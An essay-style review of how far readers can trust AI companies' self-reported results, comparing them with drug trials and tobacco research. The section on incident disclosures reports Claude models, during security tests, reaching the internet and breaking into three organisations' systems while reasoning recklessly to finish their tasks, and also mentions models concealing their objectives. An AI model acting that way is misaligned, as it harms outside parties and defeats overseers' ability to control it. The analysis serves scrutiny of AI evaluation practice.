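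The last two claims are the most convincing, since an outsider could set up a similar task and see what happens. The first depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, so both numbers may be right. Neither measures how much of the work Claude does, because lines of code differ so much in value.

METR (2026) tried in July to get from lines of code to research output. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce M times as much code, one standard economic model gives:

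speed-up in research = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.83. METR found a speed-up of more than 2 under every model it considered, and thought the true figure could be higher because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. But the calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new code is padding, M is 4 and the formula gives 2. If coding took up only 30% of researchers' time, it gives 1.9 even without padding.

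Faster coding may also fail to produce more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because code review took longer and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. Anthropic reports the same bottleneck internally.

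### What METR could check

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to an audit of these claims. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

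Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR chose how to analyse data that Anthropic produced. The 1.9 is calculated from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for models that the public can't use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, which removes Anthropic's influence over their wording. Such influence was a large part of the problem in the passive-smoking reviews. The arrangement does much less to prevent errors in the underlying measurements, and readers can't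 judge the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

The 80% is the softest of these numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, using a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its computing power to keep up. Progress then doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it to only 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times the old rate, so labour accounts for 46% of the gain. Some of the other 54% arguably belongs to AI as well, if AI is the reason the extra computing power was worth buying. More honest reporting by Anthropic wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about how to divide the credit.

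Anthropic's estimate had been no higher than METR's. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, while Greenblatt, one of the company's most careful critics, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If METR is right, Anthropic's estimate was more accurate than Greenblatt's.

Anthropic had also played down what its staff poll implied for overall progress. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress through staff uplift would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt thought that a fivefold speed-up of the staff would be enough. A low estimate of AI's effect on progress suits a company whose safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Readers who assumed that Anthropic always exaggerates this effect would have corrected the estimate in the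 wrong direction.

### Trials of coding assistants

Researchers can test whether AI makes programmers faster by giving it to some and not others. The best-known company result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, or at GitHub's owner, Microsoft. In 2022 the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Programmers earned more if they finished faster, and twelve automatic checks determined when the job was done. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%.

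Later studies of broader groups of programmers have all found smaller gains than GitHub's, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment found a gain about half as large. The choice of task is a more likely explanation than funding. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a gain of only about 21% from a trial at Google, which was also testing its own tools. GitHub's task, a simple web server, is a self-contained job of a kind that appears many times in AI models' training data. GitHub's result may be accurate for such jobs, much as a drug company's result against a placebo can be accurate.

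*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in a much harder setting. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

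METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The table lists it alongside the earlier trials.

| Trial | Setting | Change in time with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|
| Peng and colleagues | One small task, freelancers, 2022 | −55.8% (−89 to −21) |
| Becker and colleagues | Own projects, early 2025 | +19% (+2 to +39) |
| METR follow-up, original programmers | Own projects, from August 2025 | −18% (−38 to +9) |
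| METR follow-up, new programmers | Own projects, from August 2025 | −4% (−15 to +9) |

The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several AI agents at once. It called the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, but thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year before.

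So the 19% slowdown is a result about early 2025 and shouldn't be used to estimate what AI does for programmers now. METR's newest design gives everyone the same task and compares one AI model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a change of model alone. This design doesn't measure how either group would have done without AI. That is getting harder to measure, because the people best placed to take part in such a trial are the least willing to give up the tools.

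### Overrating AI without being paid to

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had no product to sell, but through self-deception, or at least honest error, they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They believed it had cut the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, so their estimate was too favourable by a factor of about 1.5.

People's estimates of their own productivity gains don't always err in the same direction. Programmers who used Copilot in GitHub's trial estimated that it made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. The control group, who did the task without Copilot and had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average estimate. The programmers' estimates therefore apparently had little to do with their experience in the trial, and a correction factor taken from METR's 16 programmers can't simply be applied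 to Anthropic's 130 employees.

A better comparison is with METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers at about the same time, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error. An engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, but the company didn't save that much time, because nobody would have spent four years on it.

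Anthropic's fourfold figure measures output on projects that people would have been working on regardless, so it falls between the two kinds of question. It isn't remarkable next to the threefold speed in METR's survey, especially as Anthropic's staff were using a stronger model than the public could. That leaves fairly little of the figure to attribute to self-interest. METR's survey has problems too, including a response rate of about 2% among the people METR emailed, and the respondents may have been unusually keen on AI.

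METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking they knew about its earlier trial and corrected their answers towards the truth, but says they may have overcorrected. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

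A company's self-interest can still affect which question it asks and whether it publishes the answer. Comparing survey averages would not reveal an unfavourable poll that the company did not publish.

### Tests meant to show that a model is safe

Developers also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks or automate AI research. Unlike with benchmarks, a company benefits from a low score on these tests. A low-effort test, with a poor harness or too few attempts, makes the model look safer.

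*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticized reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said the companies often reported that a model did well on tests of dangerous abilities and then concluded that it was not dangerous, without explaining what result would have changed their minds. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

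METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give this criticism some support. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the finding about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that, based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned changes in response, which METR took into account in a second version of its review.

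The next disagreement was more substantive. METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both cases the reassuring conclusion held up better than the argument for it. Two reviews of one company, both about automated research, are too few to show how often that happens, and they don't cover biological attacks or cyberattacks.

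### Research that companies discourage

Discounting a developer's published claims does not correct for findings it never publishes. In December 2025 WIRED reported, in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team. Its sources said the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had widened the team's scope, and a senior executive told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. The dispute is about what OpenAI chose to study and release, and outsiders cannot tell how much research it left undone or unpublished.

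OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the job included talking to METR, but that the company had objected to how Korbak did it.

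Neither account establishes that OpenAI suppressed a particular result. But outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what the official documents leave out, and the three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, the outside assessments that readers use to check the company would also be less reliable.

Social-media research shows how much a field can depend on the companies it studies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, searching public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties existed for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles mentioned one. Of the 227 articles whose authors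 declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules would have required them to disclose.

Academic editors with ties to the companies handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties to the companies.

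The ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies of their users' behaviour to studies of their products. Industrial selection, in which companies support people who already studied misinformation, could equally explain it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties or the choice of subject came first.

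Their definition of a tie is broad. The most common kind was having written a paper with a company's employee, and a tie to Microsoft counted even if the article was about Facebook. But they must also have missed many ties, because when they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. They did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies, so the 49% measures how much of the research had a connection to industry, not how far to discount its findings.

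## Where the comparison with other industries holds and where it fails

The figures for drugs, tobacco and cars depend on conditions that allowed or prevented bias in those industries' results, and AI developers share only some of those conditions. The table separates developers' benchmark scores from their claims about what happens inside the company, because outsiders can check the scores far more easily.

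| | Drug trials | Tobacco reviews and oil advertorials | Makers' tests of cars and hospital software | AI benchmark scores | Claims from inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the test? | Usually the company | The company, or authors it supports | The maker, under official rules for cars | The developer at launch, others later | The developer |
| Can outsiders obtain the product? | Yes, once approved | Yes | Yes | Yes, once released | Often not |
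| Cost and delay of a repeat | Tens of millions of dollars, years | Low, since the studies were public | Moderate | Low, days | Impossible without permission |
| Can rivals expose an error? | Yes, with their own trials | Yes, but they shared the same interest | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Does a regulator see all the data? | Most of it, for approval | No | Official car tests only | No | No |
| Are plans registered? | Often, since 2005 | No | Fixed procedure for cars only | Fixed tasks, free choice of settings | Rarely |
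| Which result suits the company? | The drug works and is safe | The harm is unproven | The product performs well | High scores | Great ability, little danger |

A company's control over a test matters most when it extends to publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's evidence under terms that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR had better terms for its later assessment of research at Anthropic, because it could tell readers about redactions, but Anthropic redacted that assessment heavily. This was probably because the later reviewers saw commercial secrets, while the earlier ones saw only a risk report. A veto is still the worse arrangement, because a company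 that uses it can leave readers unaware that a review existed. Outside reviews would then suffer from selective publication, as drug trials did.

Outsiders can repeat many AI benchmarks in days for very little money, whereas the median late-stage drug trial costs its sponsor more than $20 million. But the low cost also makes it easier for a developer to inflate its scores. Few drug makers could afford to run the same large trial ten times and publish the best result, while an AI developer could easily do this with a benchmark. The low cost therefore protects readers only if outsiders repeat the tests, and for most combinations of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a score.

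Rivals are a better safeguard in AI than they were in tobacco, but only for some claims. Google has a strong motive to expose an inflated OpenAI score. Nobody in the industry has the same motive to dispute claims that AI in general is advancing quickly, or that companies can build it safely. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in June 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), so optimism about the whole industry would have suited both. On such questions they are more like the tobacco companies, which competed for smokers but worked together to cast doubt on the harm of smoking.

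Outsiders can buy a released model, but some of the most striking results of 2026 came from models that only their developers could use. In October, OpenAI released a large set of results from one such model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Readers can still trust many of these results because a computer has checked the proofs.

### Proofs that need no discount

In a formal proof, every step follows from basic axioms and the rules of logic, usually in a form that a computer can check. Lean is mathematicians' most popular program for checking these proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how AI has made them practical. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem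 that had taken 11 days.

Once Lean has checked a proof, it hardly matters who produced it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that readers need to trust only the checking program, not the model's reasoning, and that the program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, but that interest could not get a false step past Lean. A day after the release, Aaronson remarked in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs so far. Readers could still accept the ones that Lean had checked.

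Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes Lean-checked results but objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing them is basically an appeal to authority. That is true for anyone who hasn't studied the proof, but the authority is the proof checker, not the company that wants credit for the result.

Readers do need to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the paper's claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof of that statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong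 claim.

In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and some of that code proved intermediate results. Comparing a formal statement with a paper usually takes much less work than checking the proof, though for some theorems it means reading thousands of lines of definitions.

People still have to check proofs written in ordinary prose. Three of OpenAI's October papers without Lean code were retracted because they contained a sign error. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that had seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticized it, which led to a reassessment.

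Lean also can't check how a proof was produced, which may matter more to a forecaster than the theorem does. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems attempted. The release contained 722 papers, so if each paper settled one problem, the success rate was about 18%. Reporting the number of attempts is good practice, and drug companies often failed to do it, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the number. The theorems need no discount for their source, but the account of the prompts, the attempts and any human help should be treated with the same caution as other self-reported results.

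### Anthropic's lattice results

Readers can also misjudge the importance of a theorem that is certainly true. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published computer-checked results on lattice cryptography, a leading family of methods for protecting data from future quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum attack. Anthropic had shared the findings two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day as the results.

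In the theorem's simplest case, the number of steps in an attack grows roughly as n^(c × log n), where n is the size of each structured block and c is a constant. This growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected, so enlarging the blocks would add much less security. But the two American standards that use these lattices keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The panel advised people to continue switching to the new systems, though it expected the attack to improve.

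According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic said the attack posed no real-world risk to today's security. A day later, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. Readers therefore got an outside estimate of the theorem's importance at the same time as the theorem, which they could accept without trusting Anthropic. Buyers of Epic's sepsis model waited much longer for outside results.

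One of Anthropic's findings does depend on trust, because Lean can't check a failed search. The company said it had found no better attack on lattices without this block structure, and CIRG treated that as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 50% chance that a weakness exists. The failed search lowers that chance to 17% if it would have found an existing weakness 80% of the time, but only to 47% if it would have found one 10% of the time.

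CIRG urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Readers need the same information to judge a safety test that found nothing alarming.

### When alarm and reassurance both pay

A drug maker wants its trials to show that the drug works and does little harm. An AI developer's interests are less clear, because evidence of great ability attracts investors and customers, while evidence of danger can delay a release or invite regulation. A high score on a test of whether a model can break into computer networks is evidence of both, so readers can't tell from the developer's involvement alone whether to adjust the score up or down.

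Critics often argue that companies' warnings about powerful AI are marketing. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The trade publication DRJ similarly considers Anthropic's safety documents a way of advertising what the models can do. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the main benefit was political, because talk of extinction distracted politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The Star reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline competitors.

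Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model, later repeated by the writer Yuval Noah Harari, but left out the human prompts and interventions. The omission made GPT-4 look more able and more dangerous than the full story would have.

A common reply is that executives' motives affect how far we should trust them, but not whether the danger is real. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from the website of a book that warns against racing to build superhuman AI, adds that researchers with no company to promote gave similar warnings years before these companies existed.

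Executives also play the danger down when it suits them. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified to Congress in 2023 as OpenAI's chief executive, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but not that one. Yet Olson quotes him saying in the same year, "We face existential risk." This looks more like a message that changes with the audience, as Exxon's did, than a constant effort to frighten people.

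Frightening messages can also drive customers away. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) suggests that the companies may regret their approach once they have to win over people who dislike AI. But a message that puts off consumers could still impress investors, so this doesn't settle why companies use it.

The marketing argument removes the extra credibility a warning would have if it clearly hurt the company. But it is no reason to believe the opposite of what the company says, because a warning can be good for business and still be true.

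The motive behind Anthropic's share prospectus is particularly hard to identify. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus devotes over 90 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives.

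These warnings are partly a legal duty. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that any company selling shares on Wall Street must disclose potential risks, and that SpaceX, which also develops AI, needed only 38 pages to do so. Bloomberg's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* explains that overstating what AI can do may also break securities law. A company has reason to list even remote dangers, since leaving one out could expose it to lawsuits. The prospectus is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic considers these dangers possible, but poor evidence of how likely it thinks they are.

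### How much trust an admission earns

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is a much better example of a report against the company's own interest. It disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

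At first Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It also reported a fourth incident and admitted that its pre-release tests had given no sign of misconduct this severe.

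Little of this would help to sell Claude. A company that only wanted to advertise its models' hacking skills would hardly dwell on their poor judgement or the failure of its own tests. But how much trust the disclosure earns depends on whether Anthropic could have kept quiet. OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by its own models nine days before Anthropic's first report, and the organisations that Claude attacked might have found traces. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. Hiding the break-ins would have been risky, but publishing a transcript of the worst one went well beyond what those pressures required.

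The episode also strongly supports giving outsiders access. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, and staff found it only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's first interpretation was also mistaken, in a way that favored the company. Anthropic says it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible. Honest error could explain the mistake as well as self-interest could.

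Readers should believe the admissions but treat the reassurances that accompany them as ordinary self-reported results. Anthropic says that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. It reports that in a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. Anthropic designed both the search and the simulation, and it cautions that the simulated rates may not reflect real behaviour.

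The September report also argues for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, so even the bad news supported a policy Anthropic favours. METR agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and employees, which should test the reassurances better than anything Anthropic could publish alone. Trust in these admissions should not extend to the company's other claims, since the accuracy of Exxon's climate forecasts did not carry over to its advertisements.

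### Protections that medicine has and AI lacks

A discount based on the drug figures may be too small for AI developers' results, partly because drug companies have a regulator that sees unpublished results and AI developers don't. The FDA's files, for example, included 23 antidepressant trials that never reached the journals. If an AI company ran twenty safety tests and published fifteen, outsiders would usually have no way to know that five were missing or to estimate their effect.

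FDA review may also have discouraged drug companies from publishing selectively, because they knew that officials would see any trial they had planned to use in an application, even if no journal published it. When an AI developer withholds a result, often no regulator sees it. This is a reason to expect more selective publication in AI than in drug research, although nobody has measured whether it happens.

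AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine internal information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said the report noted every case where redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the companies chose to take part, whereas a drug company must show the FDA its evidence to get approval.

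AI research also lacks registration, which seems to have made it harder to keep unfavourable drug trials unpublished. An AI benchmark partly serves the same purpose, because the company can't rewrite the questions after seeing its score. But the company can still choose the settings, repeat the test and decide whether to publish. If it leaves out a public benchmark, an outsider can buy access to the model and run the benchmark, which is far easier than recreating an unpublished drug trial.

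The lack of registration therefore matters most for staff polls, internal experiments and safety tests. A developer could register its plan for such a study with an outside body and promise to publish any result. A missing result would then be easier to notice, although the company could still try the study privately before registering it.

### Four kinds of AI claim

Computer-checked theorems have no equivalent in the older industries, but most other AI claims resemble one of four kinds of evidence found there.

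A claim about an AI model resembles a registered trial if someone outside the company chose the test in advance and would have published the result whatever it was. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to this, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand. The developer has little control over the result of such a test, although it may have tuned its model to similar ones.

Anthropic's staff poll, its record of pretraining loss and GitHub's trial of Copilot are more like unregistered trials. Each may be sound, but readers don't know what else the company measured or whether it would have published a disappointing result. The same problem applies to the failed search for better attacks on unstructured lattices, because its value depends on how much effort went into the search, which outsiders can't see.

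The scores AI developers publish when they release a model resemble vendors' tests of their own products, such as Epic's figures for its sepsis model or inventors' comparisons of their methods with older ones. The developer chooses the benchmarks, the harness and the number of attempts. Once the model is on sale, an outsider can repeat the test, and readers can rely on the outsider's score if the set-up was fair.

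A developer's overall conclusion that its model poses little danger most closely resembles the tobacco reviews, because the company interprets its own evidence and benefits from a reassuring answer. An outside review based on private data, such as METR's review of Anthropic's August report, can make such a conclusion much more credible. The comparison doesn't extend to warnings of danger, because the tobacco reviews erred towards reassurance and provide no evidence of how far a company might exaggerate a threat.

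## How large a discount the evidence supports

Matching an AI developer's claim to its closest precedent gives a reader grounds for suspicion but doesn't show how much to discount the claim. Medical reviewers have the same difficulty with drug trials. They know that sponsors' trials have more favorable results on average, but they have argued for more than a decade about how that should affect their assessment of a single trial.

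### Whether funding itself counts as a flaw

In 2013 Lisa Bero, who had co-written the study of passive-smoking reviews, proposed adding the source of funding to the standard checklist that Cochrane's reviewers use to grade trials for risk of bias. Bero argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, that researchers have measured its effect, and that the existing items don't capture it. Bero added that the bias can be present even in a field where companies pay for every trial.

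*Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) argued that there was little evidence that drug companies' trials had worse methods or more fraud than other trials. Sterne attributed the bias instead to the outcomes that companies leave out, the trials they never publish and the comparison treatments they choose. On this view, every published trial of a drug can be accurate while the pooled analysis is badly biased, because the negative trials are missing. Sterne thought this had almost certainly happened with the flu drug Tamiflu.

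Sterne's main example was Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Merck funded a trial comparing it with naproxen, an older painkiller. Of the 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. The risk of a heart attack was five times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen (interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and a Merck press release in 2001 still called Vioxx's cardiovascular safety favourable. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. The fivefold figure had been in print for about four years by then. A reader who discounted the trial because Merck had funded it would have given less weight to a warning about Merck's own product.

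Cochrane's revised checklist follows Sterne and leaves out funding, which is not among the five areas listed in *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*. But Bero's worry still applies. *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence* describes an overview of research on vaping among young people in which the only review rated "high" confidence had clear links to a tobacco multinational. That review may still be right, but readers couldn't tell from the rating.

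Since then, a group of 20 experts has worked out a compromise, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT). *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes how it works. Reviewers answer a series of questions to decide whether there is "notable concern" about the funder, the main academic researchers and the trial as a whole, and record whether they had enough information to judge. They can then analyse the trials with and without notable concern separately, or check whether the overall result holds when they exclude the trials of concern. In *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Cochrane encourages reviewers to use an unpublished version, with a paper planned for early 2026.

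TACIT doesn't say how large a percentage to discount from a sponsor's result. It also depends on having some trials that raise no concern, which can be hard to find even in medicine. Hróbjartsson, in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, puts the industry-funded share of drug trials at 69%. Readers usually have nothing to compare with a claim about work inside an AI company. Sterne's advice to look for missing results and comparisons that were too easy works well for benchmarks. Bero has the better case where outsiders can't inspect the work, because a reader who waits to find a specific flaw there will never apply a discount.

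### Doctors who marked down good and bad trials alike

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested what doctors do without such a tool. They showed 269 specialists in internal medicine abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied what each abstract disclosed about funding and whether the trial had high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up.

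The doctors recognised the better trials and trusted them more. They also trusted a trial less, and were less willing to act on it, if a drug company had funded it. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down industry-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trial was good or bad. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

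Doctors may react less strongly to funding in practice than they did in the experiment. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that participants knew the trials were fictional and the study was about funding disclosures, which could easily have made them pay more attention to the funder. Other randomised experiments found less of an effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that disclosing industry funding did not change how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a made-up antipsychotic, although they were more critical when its result was positive. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners.

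Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that doctors marked down industry-funded trials equally, whether or not the trials were rigorous. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". Whether the doctors were wrong depends on what causes the funding effect. If careless methods caused it, a rigorous trial would deserve a smaller discount, but Cochrane's comparison found that sponsored trials were about as careful as the rest. If sponsors get better results by choosing an easy comparison treatment, rigorous methods don't correct for that, and it is reasonable to mark down good and bad trials equally.

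For selective publication, the right discount depends heavily on the size of the trial. In the earlier example of a drug with a true effect size of 0.31, trials with 75 patients in each group had an average published effect of 0.45 if the company published only the significant results, so a reader would have to cut that by 31%. With 300 patients in each group, nearly every trial would reach significance, the published average would be about 0.32, and the right cut would be 2%. A flat discount therefore cuts the results of large trials too much and those of small trials too little. Likewise, an AI developer has less to gain from publishing its luckiest run on a benchmark with thousands of questions than on one with fifty.

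### Why a ratio of 1.27 fixes no discount

Cochrane's best-known figure is that sponsored studies have favourable results 1.27 times as often as others. Readers can't apply this figure directly, even to the simple question of whether a product works.

Suppose half of all products work, and independent tests give favourable results for 75% of the products that work and 25% of those that don't. A favourable result is then three times as likely for a working product as for a failing one. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the result should change a reader's estimate of whether the product works. Here, a favourable result raises the chance that the product works from 50% to 75%.

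Overall, independent tests are favourable 50% of the time, and sponsors' tests are favourable 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time. The table shows four ways sponsors could reach that rate.

| Source of the extra favourable results | Working products favoured | Failing products favoured | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a favoured product works |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
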